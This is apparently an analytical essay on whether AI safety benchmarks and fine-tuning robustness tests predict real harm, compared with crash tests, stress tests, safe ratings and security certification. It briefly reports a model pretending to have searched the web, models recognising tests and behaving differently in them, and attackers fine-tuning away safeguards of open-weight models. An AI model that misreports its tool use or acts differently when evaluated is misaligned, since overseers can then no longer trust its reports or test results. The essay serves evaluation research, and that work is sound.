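A company also needs to know how much harm to expect, and few benchmarks help with that. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks for *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% only tested for known risks in predetermined ways and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale. The team classified the benchmarks by hand and treats the exact counts as indicative.

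They propose multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of test requests for sexual content (80.6%) and about violence or extremism (84.8%), but sexual content was about 7.5 times as common in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 10,000 requests of all kinds, the model would therefore be expected to give about 115 harmful answers involving sexual content and 12 involving violence or extremism. This estimate assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the test ones, which may not be true.

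A model's potential harm also depends on how many people use it. In scenarios about teenagers who had attempted suicide, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. They estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude.

A second example goes from a benchmark result to money. It estimates the yearly cost of copyright claims for a company that offers GPT-4 Turbo to 1,000 daily users:

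| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Prompt attacks for copyrighted text that succeed, from HarmBench | 0.6% |
| Requests that are prompt attacks, from WildChat | 1% |
| Infringements that lead to a lawsuit or payment | 0.2% |
| Requests per year | 3.65 million |
| Typical damages | $31,591 |

The product is about $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to roughly $10,000 because they aim only for the nearest power of ten. The estimate may not be accurate even to that level. The 1% includes attacks unrelated to copyright, as they point out. The damages figure is also an average on a logarithmic scale, which describes a typical award, whereas an expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards raise. If awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with the spread that the review reports, the ordinary average is about $400,000 and the yearly cost is closer to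 $180,000.

Only the first of the five quantities comes from a benchmark. A similar estimate for an open-weight model would require knowing how many people try to remove its safeguards, what share succeed, what they do with the altered model, and how much damage follows. A robustness test only helps estimate the share who succeed, and the uncertainty in the other quantities could easily outweigh a modest difference in robustness.

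### What five benchmark developers reported

Benchmark developers could correct such estimates if they learned what happened after people used their tests. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers, recruited mostly through professional contacts and social media. The developers often did not know whether anyone was using their benchmarks, or for what. Those working in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to break a model, rather than on published benchmarks.

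All five interviewees knew that benchmarks go out of date, for instance when test questions end up in training data, but only one regularly updated theirs. Another had planned to but lost the incentive because of a lack of feedback. Five people can't represent the field, and Li and colleagues present the study as an early snapshot. Still, the interviews suggest that predictive validity gets little attention partly because benchmark designers may never see the outcomes their tests are meant to predict.

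### The gap between tests and use

In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world. One of their examples is *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), which studied models fine-tuned to sound caring. The instructions for rewriting answers asked for empathy and reassurance but required every fact to stay the same. According to Bengio and colleagues, the warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about the same as the others on benchmarks, so a robustness test that used those benchmarks would have found no damage.

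The other example is a medical study with more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, but the example doesn't show whether models with lower scores did worse, and a test of predictive validity would need that comparison.

### Test scores and behaviour after release

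*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the behaviour of OpenAI's models in simulated conversations before release with their behaviour in real ones afterwards. Before each release, the team took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving the user about tools. After the release, the team graded real conversations with the new model in the same way. The study covers four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

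For nine kinds of forbidden content, they could compare this simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests. The usual test consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They used both methods to predict whether each kind of content would become more or less common with the next model. The usual test was right in 16 of 27 cases and the simulation in 20, while random guessing would average 13 or 14. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the usual test was right 7 times and the simulation 12 times.

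The usual test could be badly wrong about changes in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the test but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 answers in real use. Three of the test's 11 errors concerned extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer on that topic in the test, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction.

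Williams and colleagues also predicted the rates themselves. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, probably in large part because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but no better on average. Its largest error concerned a model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. The team traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which better engineering might remove.

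The simulation probably did better than the usual test because it used ordinary conversations. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it. When the team asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, the model correctly identified at least 98.9% of the material from several conventional tests and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

These results cover ordinary ChatGPT use, and the outcome measured is another model's judgement of the answers, not injury or loss. The method also can't reliably detect rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. Misuse of an altered open-weight model is both rare and unlike ordinary use, so simulating ordinary conversations would provide little evidence about it.

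### Why misuse is hard to compare with robustness scores

None of the fine-tuning studies described so far compares a robustness score with recorded misuse. OpenAI could compare forecasts with outcomes because it keeps records of conversations on its own service, but a developer can't see what people do with a model they download and run on their own computers. If harm follows, investigators may never learn which model the person used or whether anyone had fine-tuned it. Bengio and colleagues report that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge how well risk management works for AI in general.

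Even good records wouldn't be enough, because people attack some models more often than others. Suppose 1,000 people try to remove the safeguards of a popular, capable model and 10% succeed, while 50 people try with an obscure one and 50% succeed. That produces 100 altered copies of the first model and 25 of the second, so the more robust model looks four times as dangerous if researchers only count copies. They would need to know the number of attempts, or compare models of similar ability and popularity, of which there are few. If only 1% of the cases were reported, they would expect one report for the first model and 0.25 for the second, far too few to compare them.

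Developers also act on the scores. A company that finds its model easy to retrain for harm may keep the weights private or remove dangerous material before release. The models with the worst scores then have no record of misuse after release, and the range of scores among released models narrows. Doctors face a similar problem when they evaluate a test for heart disease. If they successfully treat everyone the test identifies as high-risk, those patients may do as well as the rest, and the test will seem to have predicted nothing.

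Some partial outcomes are easier to observe. A company that sells fine-tuning keeps the customers' examples and the resulting models, so it could compare pre-launch robustness scores with the harmful versions it later finds. For open-weight models, researchers could record how soon people publish versions without refusals and how much training those versions took. Both approaches would measure tampering, which robustness scores are meant to predict, but not the harm that follows.

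New incident-reporting rules may add some data on harm. The EU's Code of Practice covers reports of serious incidents involving the most advanced models, and California's SB 53 also sets reporting requirements. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to judge the effect of such rules. To be useful for a study of robustness scores, the reports would need to include the model's name and whether anyone had modified it.

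## What crash tests and financial stress tests have predicted

Car-safety researchers have the outcome records that are missing for open-weight models. Police report crashes, and the US government records every fatal one, so researchers can check whether cars that did well in the laboratory also protect people on the road. Financial regulators eventually learn whether the institutions that passed their tests survive. Forecasting should be easier in these fields than in security, because road hazards and falls in house prices don't adapt to get around a test, as attackers can.

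### Two cars in the same collision

Since model year 1979, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has crashed new cars head-on into a barrier at 35 miles an hour and measured the forces on belted dummies. Road death rates are hard to compare with these results because the rates largely reflect who drives each car. A fast car that is popular with young men may protect its driver well and still be in many fatal crashes.

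Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, an NHTSA study, avoided this problem by looking only at head-on collisions between two cars. Both drivers are in the same crash, so it hardly matters which of them was driving badly. He found 396 such collisions in which both models had been tested, both drivers wore belts and at least one driver died. He then used the two cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes to calculate how many deaths to expect in each car. By his formulas, a 50-year-old woman in a 2,500-pound car is 10.8 times as likely to die as a 20-year-old man in the 3,000-pound car that hits her.

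In 125 of the collisions, the test dummy's chest had undergone more than 56 g (56 times the acceleration of gravity) in one model and no more than that in the other. In the better cars, 74 drivers died, compared with 77.6 expected. In the worse cars, 80 died, compared with 68.2 expected. The reduction in risk is

1 − (74/80) / (77.6/68.2) = 0.19

or 19%. A score combining the head, chest and leg measurements gave 26%. That figure probably flatters the test slightly, because Kahane chose the weights in the combined score to fit these same collisions, but his other measures and cut-offs gave reductions of 14% to 24%.

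Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks*, made a similar comparison for the European test programme, using Swedish police reports of two-car crashes and adjusting for car weight. Drivers of three- or four-star cars had about a 30% lower risk of severe or fatal injury than drivers of two-star or unrated cars. The difference disappeared when the researchers included minor injuries. They had only 59 severe or fatal cases involving four-star cars, and they warn that the result applies to groups of cars and can't be relied on for an individual car model.

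### Side impacts and the strength of the cabin

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, runs its own crash tests and rates vehicles good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its original side test, a 1,500-kilogram barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the driver's side at 50 kilometres an hour. Teoh and Lund's *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* compared the ratings with deaths from 2000 to 2009 for 72 groups of vehicles. All the vehicles had side airbags for the head and torso as standard, so the comparison shows what the test measures beyond the presence of an airbag.

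In left-side crashes recorded by police, 92 of every 100,000 drivers died in vehicles rated good for driver protection, compared with 347 of every 100,000 in vehicles rated poor. After controlling for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, the risk of death was 70% lower in vehicles rated good than in those rated poor. The data still couldn't show whether drivers of vehicles rated poor had more violent crashes.

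Teoh and Lund also tested which parts of the overall rating predicted deaths. The rating combines several measurements, including forces on the dummy's chest and pelvis and how far the side of the vehicle pushes into the cabin. When they put all of these in one statistical model, only the rating for the vehicle's structure, which reflects that intrusion, significantly predicted deaths. In a later analysis that Mueller describes, lower individual crash measurements were also associated with a lower risk of death, so the benefit didn't come only from crossing the threshold for a better rating.

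A strong cabin should also protect people in other kinds of crash, and it may have done so here. Per registered vehicle, deaths in frontal, rear, far-side and other crashes were 53% to 65% lower in the good vehicles than in the poor ones. These figures aren't adjusted for who was driving, and some good vehicles may also have had better technology for avoiding crashes. But if stronger cabins explain even part of the difference, carmakers who improved their scores on one test also improved protection that the test didn't measure. For language models, the equivalent would be a fine-tuning defence that also made prompt attacks less effective.

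### What the star ratings couldn't distinguish

The studies above come mostly from people who worked for the organisations that ran the tests. An outside review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was less favourable. GAO's *Reliability and Validity of DOT Crash Tests* (1995) examined whether NHTSA's results were repeatable. NHTSA had once crashed 12 consecutively built Chevrolet Citations, and their head injury scores ranged from 495 to 954, against a legal limit of 1,000. GAO also compared NHTSA's results for 119 models with the manufacturers' versions of the same test. The driver's star rating matched for only 55% of the models, and the estimated injury risks correlated at 0.72.

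If a single crash test has a reliability of 0.72, Spearman's rule limits its correlation with any outcome to √0.72, or about 0.85. The true reliability could be higher, because the manufacturers may not have copied the test exactly. Even so, NHTSA usually crashed one car of each model and published the result as if it described them all.

GAO then divided the models into fifths by their test results and calculated death rates for belted drivers in frontal crashes:

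| Models, by injury risk in the test | Average injury risk in the test | Driver deaths per 100,000 registered vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.093 | 0.503 |
| Second | 0.140 | 0.577 |
| Third | 0.192 | 0.573 |
| Fourth | 0.307 | 0.497 |
| Highest fifth | 0.723 | 0.642 |

The highest-risk fifth had a significantly higher death rate than the others, which didn't differ significantly from one another. So the test could identify bad cars but couldn't rank the rest. It was also a poor guide to the size of the difference. Injury risk in the test was nearly eight times as high in the worst group as in the best, but the death rate was only 28% higher. Some of that gap is expected because these death rates depend on how people drive as well as how well the car protects them.

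GAO ran short of data even with national crash records. Another of its analyses began with 14,253 vehicles from a sample of police-reported crashes, but after GAO matched them to tested models and dropped cases with missing information, only 46 drivers in single-car crashes and 131 in two-car crashes remained. In the unweighted data, test results had no significant relationship with hospitalisation or death in either group. A relationship appeared for two-car crashes when GAO weighted the sample to represent the whole country, but it doubted that the weights were still valid for so few cases. A study of misuse would start with far fewer incidents and lose many of them in the same way.

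Evidence that a test works for one class of vehicle may not apply to another. *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007) describes Virginia Commonwealth University research in which official ratings generally matched the road records of passenger cars but not those of trucks.

### When the point of impact moved

In 1995, IIHS began rating cars with a frontal test in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. The ratings predicted driver deaths in head-on crashes. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) reports that when two rated vehicles collided head-on, the driver of a vehicle rated good had about 74% lower odds of dying than the driver of one rated poor. The estimate is rough, with confidence limits of 28% and 91%, and for a wider range of two-vehicle crashes the reduction was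 34% and not statistically significant. According to IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real world crashes*, the researchers controlled for vehicle weight and the driver's age and gender.

Carmakers improved their designs until nearly every new model earned a good rating. But people still died in frontal crashes, many of which involved only the car's front corner, as when the car clips a tree. Among cars with good frontal ratings, such crashes made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed someone in the front seats, according to research cited in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012).

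In 2012, IIHS introduced a test of this kind. It kept the speed at 40 miles an hour but reduced the overlap to 25% of the car's width, so the crash force largely bypasses the structure that absorbs it in a wider impact. IIHS first tested 11 luxury and near-luxury models, which usually get new safety features early. Two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor, according to WGBH's *Luxury cars do poorly in new type of crash test* (2012). Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL, Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings* reports that the institute's president, Adrian Lund, said most carmakers designed their vehicles to "ace" the existing frontal tests.

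Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned good ratings. But IIHS had tested only the driver's side. Its engineers ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that were all rated good on the driver's side (*Small overlap gap*, 2016). Only one did well enough for a good rating. Three were acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the poor one, a Toyota RAV4, the impact pushed the structure 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and the door opened. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, identify this kind of intrusion as the main reason for the difference between the two sides.

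When the engineers removed the bumper covers, only two of the seven vehicles looked different on the left and the right. Two others looked symmetrical, but the crash pushed their structure much further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, so inspection couldn't replace the crash test. Some of the smaller differences between the sides may have been due to chance or to the steering and pedal supports, which brace the driver's side of any car.

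IIHS also ran its older, wider-overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, and both did well. Carmakers sell many of the same designs in countries where people drive on the left, and testers there hit the other side of the car. Protection was therefore the same on both sides in the older test, but often not in the newer one, which IIHS ran only on the driver's side. After IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in 2017, five of seven small SUVs in a later round earned good ratings, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018).

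Carmakers designed for the test as it was, which IIHS had encouraged them to do in the short term. Even without an attacker, this was enough to make a good score on the left side of the car a poor predictor of protection on the right. A developer who hardens a model against one published set of fine-tuning attacks has the same incentive to design for the test.

Drivers still benefited from the driver-side improvements. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, found that drivers of vehicles with a good small overlap rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. This reduction is much smaller than Farmer's 74%, but the new ratings compare cars that nearly all did well in the older test, and the deaths include every type of frontal crash. If corner impacts cause a quarter of these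 deaths and the new designs help only in those impacts, a 12% overall reduction means the designs prevent nearly half of corner-impact deaths.

A rating also loses its predictive value once every car earns the top grade. IIHS reports that 99% of rated vehicles eventually earned a good rating in its original side test, up from about one in five at the start, while side impacts still accounted for 23% of deaths among people in passenger vehicles. The institute responded with a harder side test. *Using real-world crash data to develop new crash tests* describes how IIHS looks for patterns in serious crashes that its current ratings miss and builds new tests around them. Crash tests have stayed useful for decades partly because testers use records of real crashes to decide what to test next.

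### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders and guarantee the payments to investors. They need enough capital to cover the losses if too many borrowers default. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to test whether they could survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and large changes in interest rates. The law based the severity of the losses on the worst default rates that any area with at least 5% of the US population had experienced for two years or more. It then added 30% to the required capital to cover failures of management and operations.

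Before 2008, OFHEO's stress test predicted that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would survive a severe downturn. In July 2008, OFHEO still classed them as adequately capitalized, a status that required passing the test. In September, the government took control of both, and the Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into them.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) call the test a "spectacular failure" in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*. They studied the part of OFHEO's model that predicted the performance of 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, and found two main faults. OFHEO never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, and it assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

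A model with fixed parameters assumes that borrowers with the same recorded characteristics will keep defaulting at the same rate. Lenders loosened their standards in the years before the crisis, so loans that resembled older ones on paper could be much riskier. The model could underestimate losses even if it had the right house prices. Testing new language models with old attacks carries a similar risk, since people may now use different attacks.

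The mild price scenario would have caused errors even in a perfect model, because mortgage losses don't grow in proportion to the fall in prices. Suppose a borrower owes $160,000 on a house worth $200,000 and can no longer pay. If prices have fallen by 15%, the house sells for $170,000 and the lender gets its money back. If they have fallen by 30%, it sells for $140,000 and the lender loses $20,000. A regulator who tested only the 15% fall would find no loss, but national house prices fell by roughly a quarter between 2006 and 2012. Short fine-tuning tests can similarly miss failures that longer fine-tuning would cause.

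### Safety factors and the load they assume

Engineers who can't forecast a load exactly build in a margin. A safety factor is a structure's strength divided by the largest load its designers expect, so a beam expected to carry at most 10 tonnes but able to hold 20 has a safety factor of 2. The margin is meant to cover unexpectedly heavy loads, weak materials, design errors and gaps in the theory of how structures fail. In 2006, Jonas Clausen, Sven Ove Hansson and Fred Nilsson compared this practice with toxicology, where regulators often set the limit for people by dividing a dose that doesn't harm animals by 100.

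Che and colleagues apply this idea to language models. They treat tampering as a heavier load than any prompt, so a model that withstands tampering should withstand prompts by a margin. This held for most of the models they tested, but it depends on assumptions about the size and kind of load. Engineers can usually check those assumptions, while AI developers often can't.

A margin of a given size is only useful if much larger loads are very rare. Suppose the heaviest load on a beam each year averages 10 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes, and follows a bell curve. A beam that holds 20 tonnes will then be overloaded in about 3 years out of 10 million. Suppose instead that the chance of the year's heaviest load exceeding x tonnes is 1/x. Strengthening the beam from 10 tonnes to 20 then only cuts the yearly chance of overload from 10% to 5%, and cutting it to 0.1% would take a beam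 that holds 1,000 tonnes.

Fine-tuning attacks on open-weight models are closer to the second case. Gravity and the size of lorries limit the load on a bridge, but longer training costs an attacker very little, so testing at twice the expected budget adds little assurance. Safety factors make more sense for a closed model whose users can only send prompts, because the company controls their access and the tampering test gives testers more access than those users have.

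The extra strength must also suit the type of load. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady pressure of much stronger winds, but not for the twisting motion that destroyed it. A larger margin against steady pressure might not have saved it. Fine-tuning and prompting can also be different types of load. In Che and colleagues' refusal experiment, the multi-turn prompt attack often did more damage than tampering did, although it would count as the lighter load.

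### Which of these conditions fine-tuning tests meet

Crash tests predicted deaths partly because the hazard was stable. A head-on collision in 1991 involved the same forces as one in 1979, and better ratings didn't change how cars collided. For fine-tuning tests, the hazard is stable only when the same attack is repeated, because attackers can change their methods. The mortgage test shows that a hazard can also change without anyone trying to defeat the test.

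Crash-test researchers could also observe many outcomes, and they needed many: even with 396 fatal collisions, Kahane could detect differences only between broad groups of cars. OFHEO had no nationwide housing collapse to check its stress test's forecast against until it was too late to correct the forecast. Fine-tuning researchers have no record of misuse to check, but they can produce outcomes in the laboratory.

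The mechanism was also known, at least for side impacts, where a cabin that resists intrusion leaves the driver room to survive. For fine-tuning tests, the mechanism is partly known. Researchers understand fairly well why data filtering works, but they understand much less about why a particular refusal defence resists one training run and fails in the next, so they have less reason to expect its results to hold against an attack they haven't tried.

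Fine-tuning researchers could also adapt Kahane's method of comparing two cars in the same crash. Organisers could give the same outside attackers two defended models in random order, with equal time and computing power for each, so that differences in the number and skill of attackers would largely cancel out. The results would show whether the model with the better robustness score also takes outsiders longer to break, but not how much harm would follow once it was broken.

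## What tests of safes, chips, pills and ciphers have predicted

Safes, security chips, misuse-resistant painkillers and ciphers are more like fine-tuning defences than cars are, because people deliberately look for ways around them. Testers in all four fields try to defeat the protection before anyone relies on it.

### Fifteen minutes with a burglar's tools

To earn a TL-15 rating from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing company, a safe must keep out UL's experts, who know its design, for 15 minutes while they attack the door and front face with common hand tools, drills and similar equipment. The experts succeed if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches, and the clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe. A TL-30 safe must last 30 minutes against a longer list of tools, and further ratings add cutting torches or explosives.

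Qi and colleagues, whose repeated attacks broke RepNoise and TAR, cite the TL-15 safe rating as a model for security claims. The rating doesn't cover attacks longer than 15 minutes, cutting torches or the back of the safe. They argue that a developer who calls a safeguard durable without qualification has to test it against every change an attacker could make to the weights, and that a developer who can't do that should describe a more limited attacker and test thoroughly within those limits.

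A 15-minute limit is useful because a burglar usually has to finish before somebody comes. A TL-15 safe should hold if an alarm brings guards within ten minutes, but it may not if they take 40. An owner who knows the guards' response time can therefore use the rating to predict whether the safe will hold. An open-weight model has no equivalent response time, because an attacker working on a private computer sets off no alarm. A defence that makes the attack take 15 hours instead of 15 minutes makes it more expensive, but nobody will interrupt it.

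Insurers consider the ratings when deciding how much cover to offer. Published comparisons of ratings with later burglaries seem to be scarce, so it is hard to tell how much better a TL-30 safe does than a TL-15 one in practice. There is better evidence of what the ratings leave out. UL tests locks under separate standards, and a flawed electronic lock can let someone open a strong safe without drilling. In 2025, the security researchers James Rowley and Mark Omo showed that they could open safes from several brands within seconds through flaws in an electronic lock made by Securam. The company planned to fix new locks but not those already in use, and suggested that worried owners buy a replacement.

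### Adding up an attacker's difficulties

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products, including firewalls, operating systems and the chips in passports and bank cards. The maker describes the product, the threats it should resist and the security functions it provides, and an independent laboratory checks these claims. Evaluation assurance levels run from 1 to 7, each requiring more documentation, testing and analysis than the last. An evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023).

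The laboratory also looks for attacks that work and scores how hard each one is. Version 3.1 of the evaluation method gives points for five factors:

| Factor | Easiest case | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Closely guarded secrets: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
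| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of custom-built equipment: 9 |

An attack with a total below 10 requires only "basic" potential. A total of 10 to 13 requires "enhanced-basic" potential, 14 to 19 "moderate" and 20 to 24 "high". An attack with a total above 24 is considered beyond even a high-potential attacker. The easiest attack that works determines the product's resistance, however difficult the others are. This rule avoids the problem with TAR's published average, in which many failed attacks obscured a few successful ones.

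Suppose an attack needs an expert (6 points), a month (4), public information (0), easy access to the product (1) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 15, which means the attack requires moderate attack potential. If someone then publishes a program that lets a layman repeat the attack in an afternoon on an ordinary computer, only the point for access remains, so the score falls to 1 although the product hasn't changed. For smart cards, evaluators score discovering an attack and repeating it separately, then add the two scores, so a laboratory can see when an attack is hard to find but easy to repeat.

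On the general scale, ordinary fine-tuning of an open-weight model would get about 3 points for a proficient attacker, or 7 if rented processors count as specialised equipment. Both totals are in the lowest band. A better defence could add points for time, expertise and equipment, but not for access, since every attacker has a copy of the model.

Because attacks get easier, certificates go out of date. Certificates that countries accept from one another normally last five years and then move to an archive. A laboratory can reassess an unchanged product against current attacks, and the maker can have small changes approved without a full evaluation. About 70% of the 5,356 certificates that Janovsky and colleagues collected were already in the archive.

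### Do higher assurance levels go with fewer flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues used these certificates in something close to a study of predictive validity. They wrote software to match each product to entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known security flaws and rates their severity. They found at least one flaw for 362 products, or about 7%. About 59% of the flaws became public after the product was certified. The other 41% were already public, although some of those products may have included a fix.

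For products other than smart cards, they compared the certification requirements with flaws disclosed while the certificate was valid. The figures are rank correlations, and a negative number means that stricter requirements went with fewer or less severe flaws:

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
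| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Handling of reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The overall level barely predicted how many flaws people would find. It predicted their severity better, and vulnerability assessment, the requirement most like an attack test, predicted severity better still. But a correlation of −0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variance in the severity rankings. Severity can also be averaged only for products with a known flaw, so this result covers a small minority of the certificates.

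Makers choose which level to apply for, and their choice depends on the kind of product. An operating system and a simple network switch would differ in their number of known flaws whatever their certification levels, because the operating system is far larger and attracts more researchers. The correlations therefore don't show that stricter evaluation made any product safer.

The last row of the table may reflect differences in reporting more than differences in security. Products with stricter procedures for handling flaws had slightly more recorded flaws, possibly because their makers look harder and publish what they find. Janovsky and colleagues write that they encountered no positive association, but they tested only for negative ones. If researchers ever collect reports of misused language models, the developers who report misuse most openly could likewise appear to have the most dangerous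 models.

The table leaves out smart cards, which undergo some of the most demanding evaluations. The database contained only two distinct flaws affecting them, spread over 23 certificates, and Janovsky and colleagues concluded that the industry mostly reports its flaws elsewhere. Their other counts are probably also too low, because their software left out doubtful matches. They checked a sample of its matches by hand and found that 89% were correct.

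Some certificates also rest on convenient assumptions. One network camera was certified on the assumption that no attacker could connect a device to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested attacks made that way. Makers pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, which gives both sides a reason to accept narrow tests. Readers of a robustness score similarly need to know which attacks the developer ruled out in advance.

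### ROCA

In October 2017, researchers announced a flaw called ROCA in a software library that the German chipmaker Infineon supplied with its security chips. Many of the chips and the cards built on them had Common Criteria certificates. Two of the researchers later worked on *sec-certs*.

The library created keys for RSA, a widely used form of encryption. An RSA key contains a public number n, the product of two large secret primes, p and q. Anyone who can work out p and q from n can decrypt messages or forge signatures. Finding the primes is impractical if they are random enough, but Infineon's library generated them using a shortcut that gave them a recognisable structure. CircleID's *Two More Crypto Holes* (2017) put the cost of recovering one key of the usual length at more than $40,000, for 17 days of work on 1,000 rented processor cores. Checking whether a key had the flaw was quick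 and cheap.

The attack adapted a mathematical method that Don Coppersmith had published in 1996, so much of the necessary theory was available when laboratories evaluated the chips, but they missed this application of it. Evaluators can only score attacks they think of. This attack didn't require touching the chip, so tests of the chip's physical defences didn't show whether it could resist the attack.

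The flaw spread because products shared the library. Janovsky and colleagues' software linked it directly to 16 certificates and found 119 others that referred to those. A reference may mean that one product contains another or only mentions it, and *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, 2024) later added this distinction to the analysis. A related case, Minerva, shows another way a certified part can fail. The library involved offered both protected functions and faster, unprotected ones, and the makers of a certified card had probably used the fast ones by mistake.

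Estonia had put the vulnerable chips in its national identity cards. In June 2017, an Austrian organisation sent EU member states a warning that named two affected products. Searching every certificate connected to those two would not have turned up the Estonian card, because it used a different chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with their cards. In November, it suspended the electronic certificates of about 760,000 cards and let their holders install an update. Developers similarly build many open-weight models from a few base models, but the developer of a base model can't suspend the models built from it.

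### Painkillers that are harder to misuse

Some drug companies sell opioid painkillers in forms meant to discourage people from snorting or injecting them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separated the evidence for such products into stages in its 2015 guidance. Before sale, laboratory studies measure how well the product resists attempts to defeat it. Blood-level studies and clinical studies then compare its effects with those of an ordinary version. In the clinical studies, experienced recreational users rate how much they like the drug.

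If the results are good, the company can state on the label that it expects the product to deter certain kinds of misuse. Only studies done after the product goes on sale can show whether misuse, overdoses and deaths fall. The FDA also stresses that "abuse-deterrent" doesn't mean "abuse-proof". A fine-tuning test corresponds to the laboratory stage, and nobody has yet done the equivalent of the after-sale studies for AI models.

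The best-studied case is OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone. In August 2010, its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a reformulated tablet and stopped shipping the old one. In the intranasal study described on the label, users' peak liking averaged about 80 for the new version and 94 for the old one, on a scale where 50 is neutral and 100 is the strongest liking. Because users still liked the new version, a reader of this study might have expected the reformulation to have a modest effect.

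Theodore Cicero and colleagues surveyed people entering treatment for opioid dependence and reported in 2012 that the share naming OxyContin as their main drug had fallen from 35.6% to 12.8% within 21 months of its reformulation. They also interviewed 103 people who had misused both versions. About a quarter had found a way around the new formulation, and two-thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

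Two groups of economists then studied how the switch affected deaths. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2018) compared US states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010. Heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been more common, as would be expected if the reformulation pushed people towards heroin. The economists attribute a substantial share of the national rise in heroin deaths to the reformulation, and in an earlier version of their paper they estimated that share at up to 80%.

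William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and that heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Those deaths rose more in areas where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They found that deaths from heroin and other opioids combined did not fall, because a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the reformulation prevented.

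Neither study was an experiment, and heroin was becoming cheaper and easier to get in some of the same places. Wilson Compton and colleagues argued in 2016 that heroin use had begun to rise before the reformulation, which weakens the case that the new tablet was the main cause of the heroin epidemic. But the earlier rise does not easily explain the sudden change in September 2010 or the differences between states, so at least a sizeable part of the effect is probably real.

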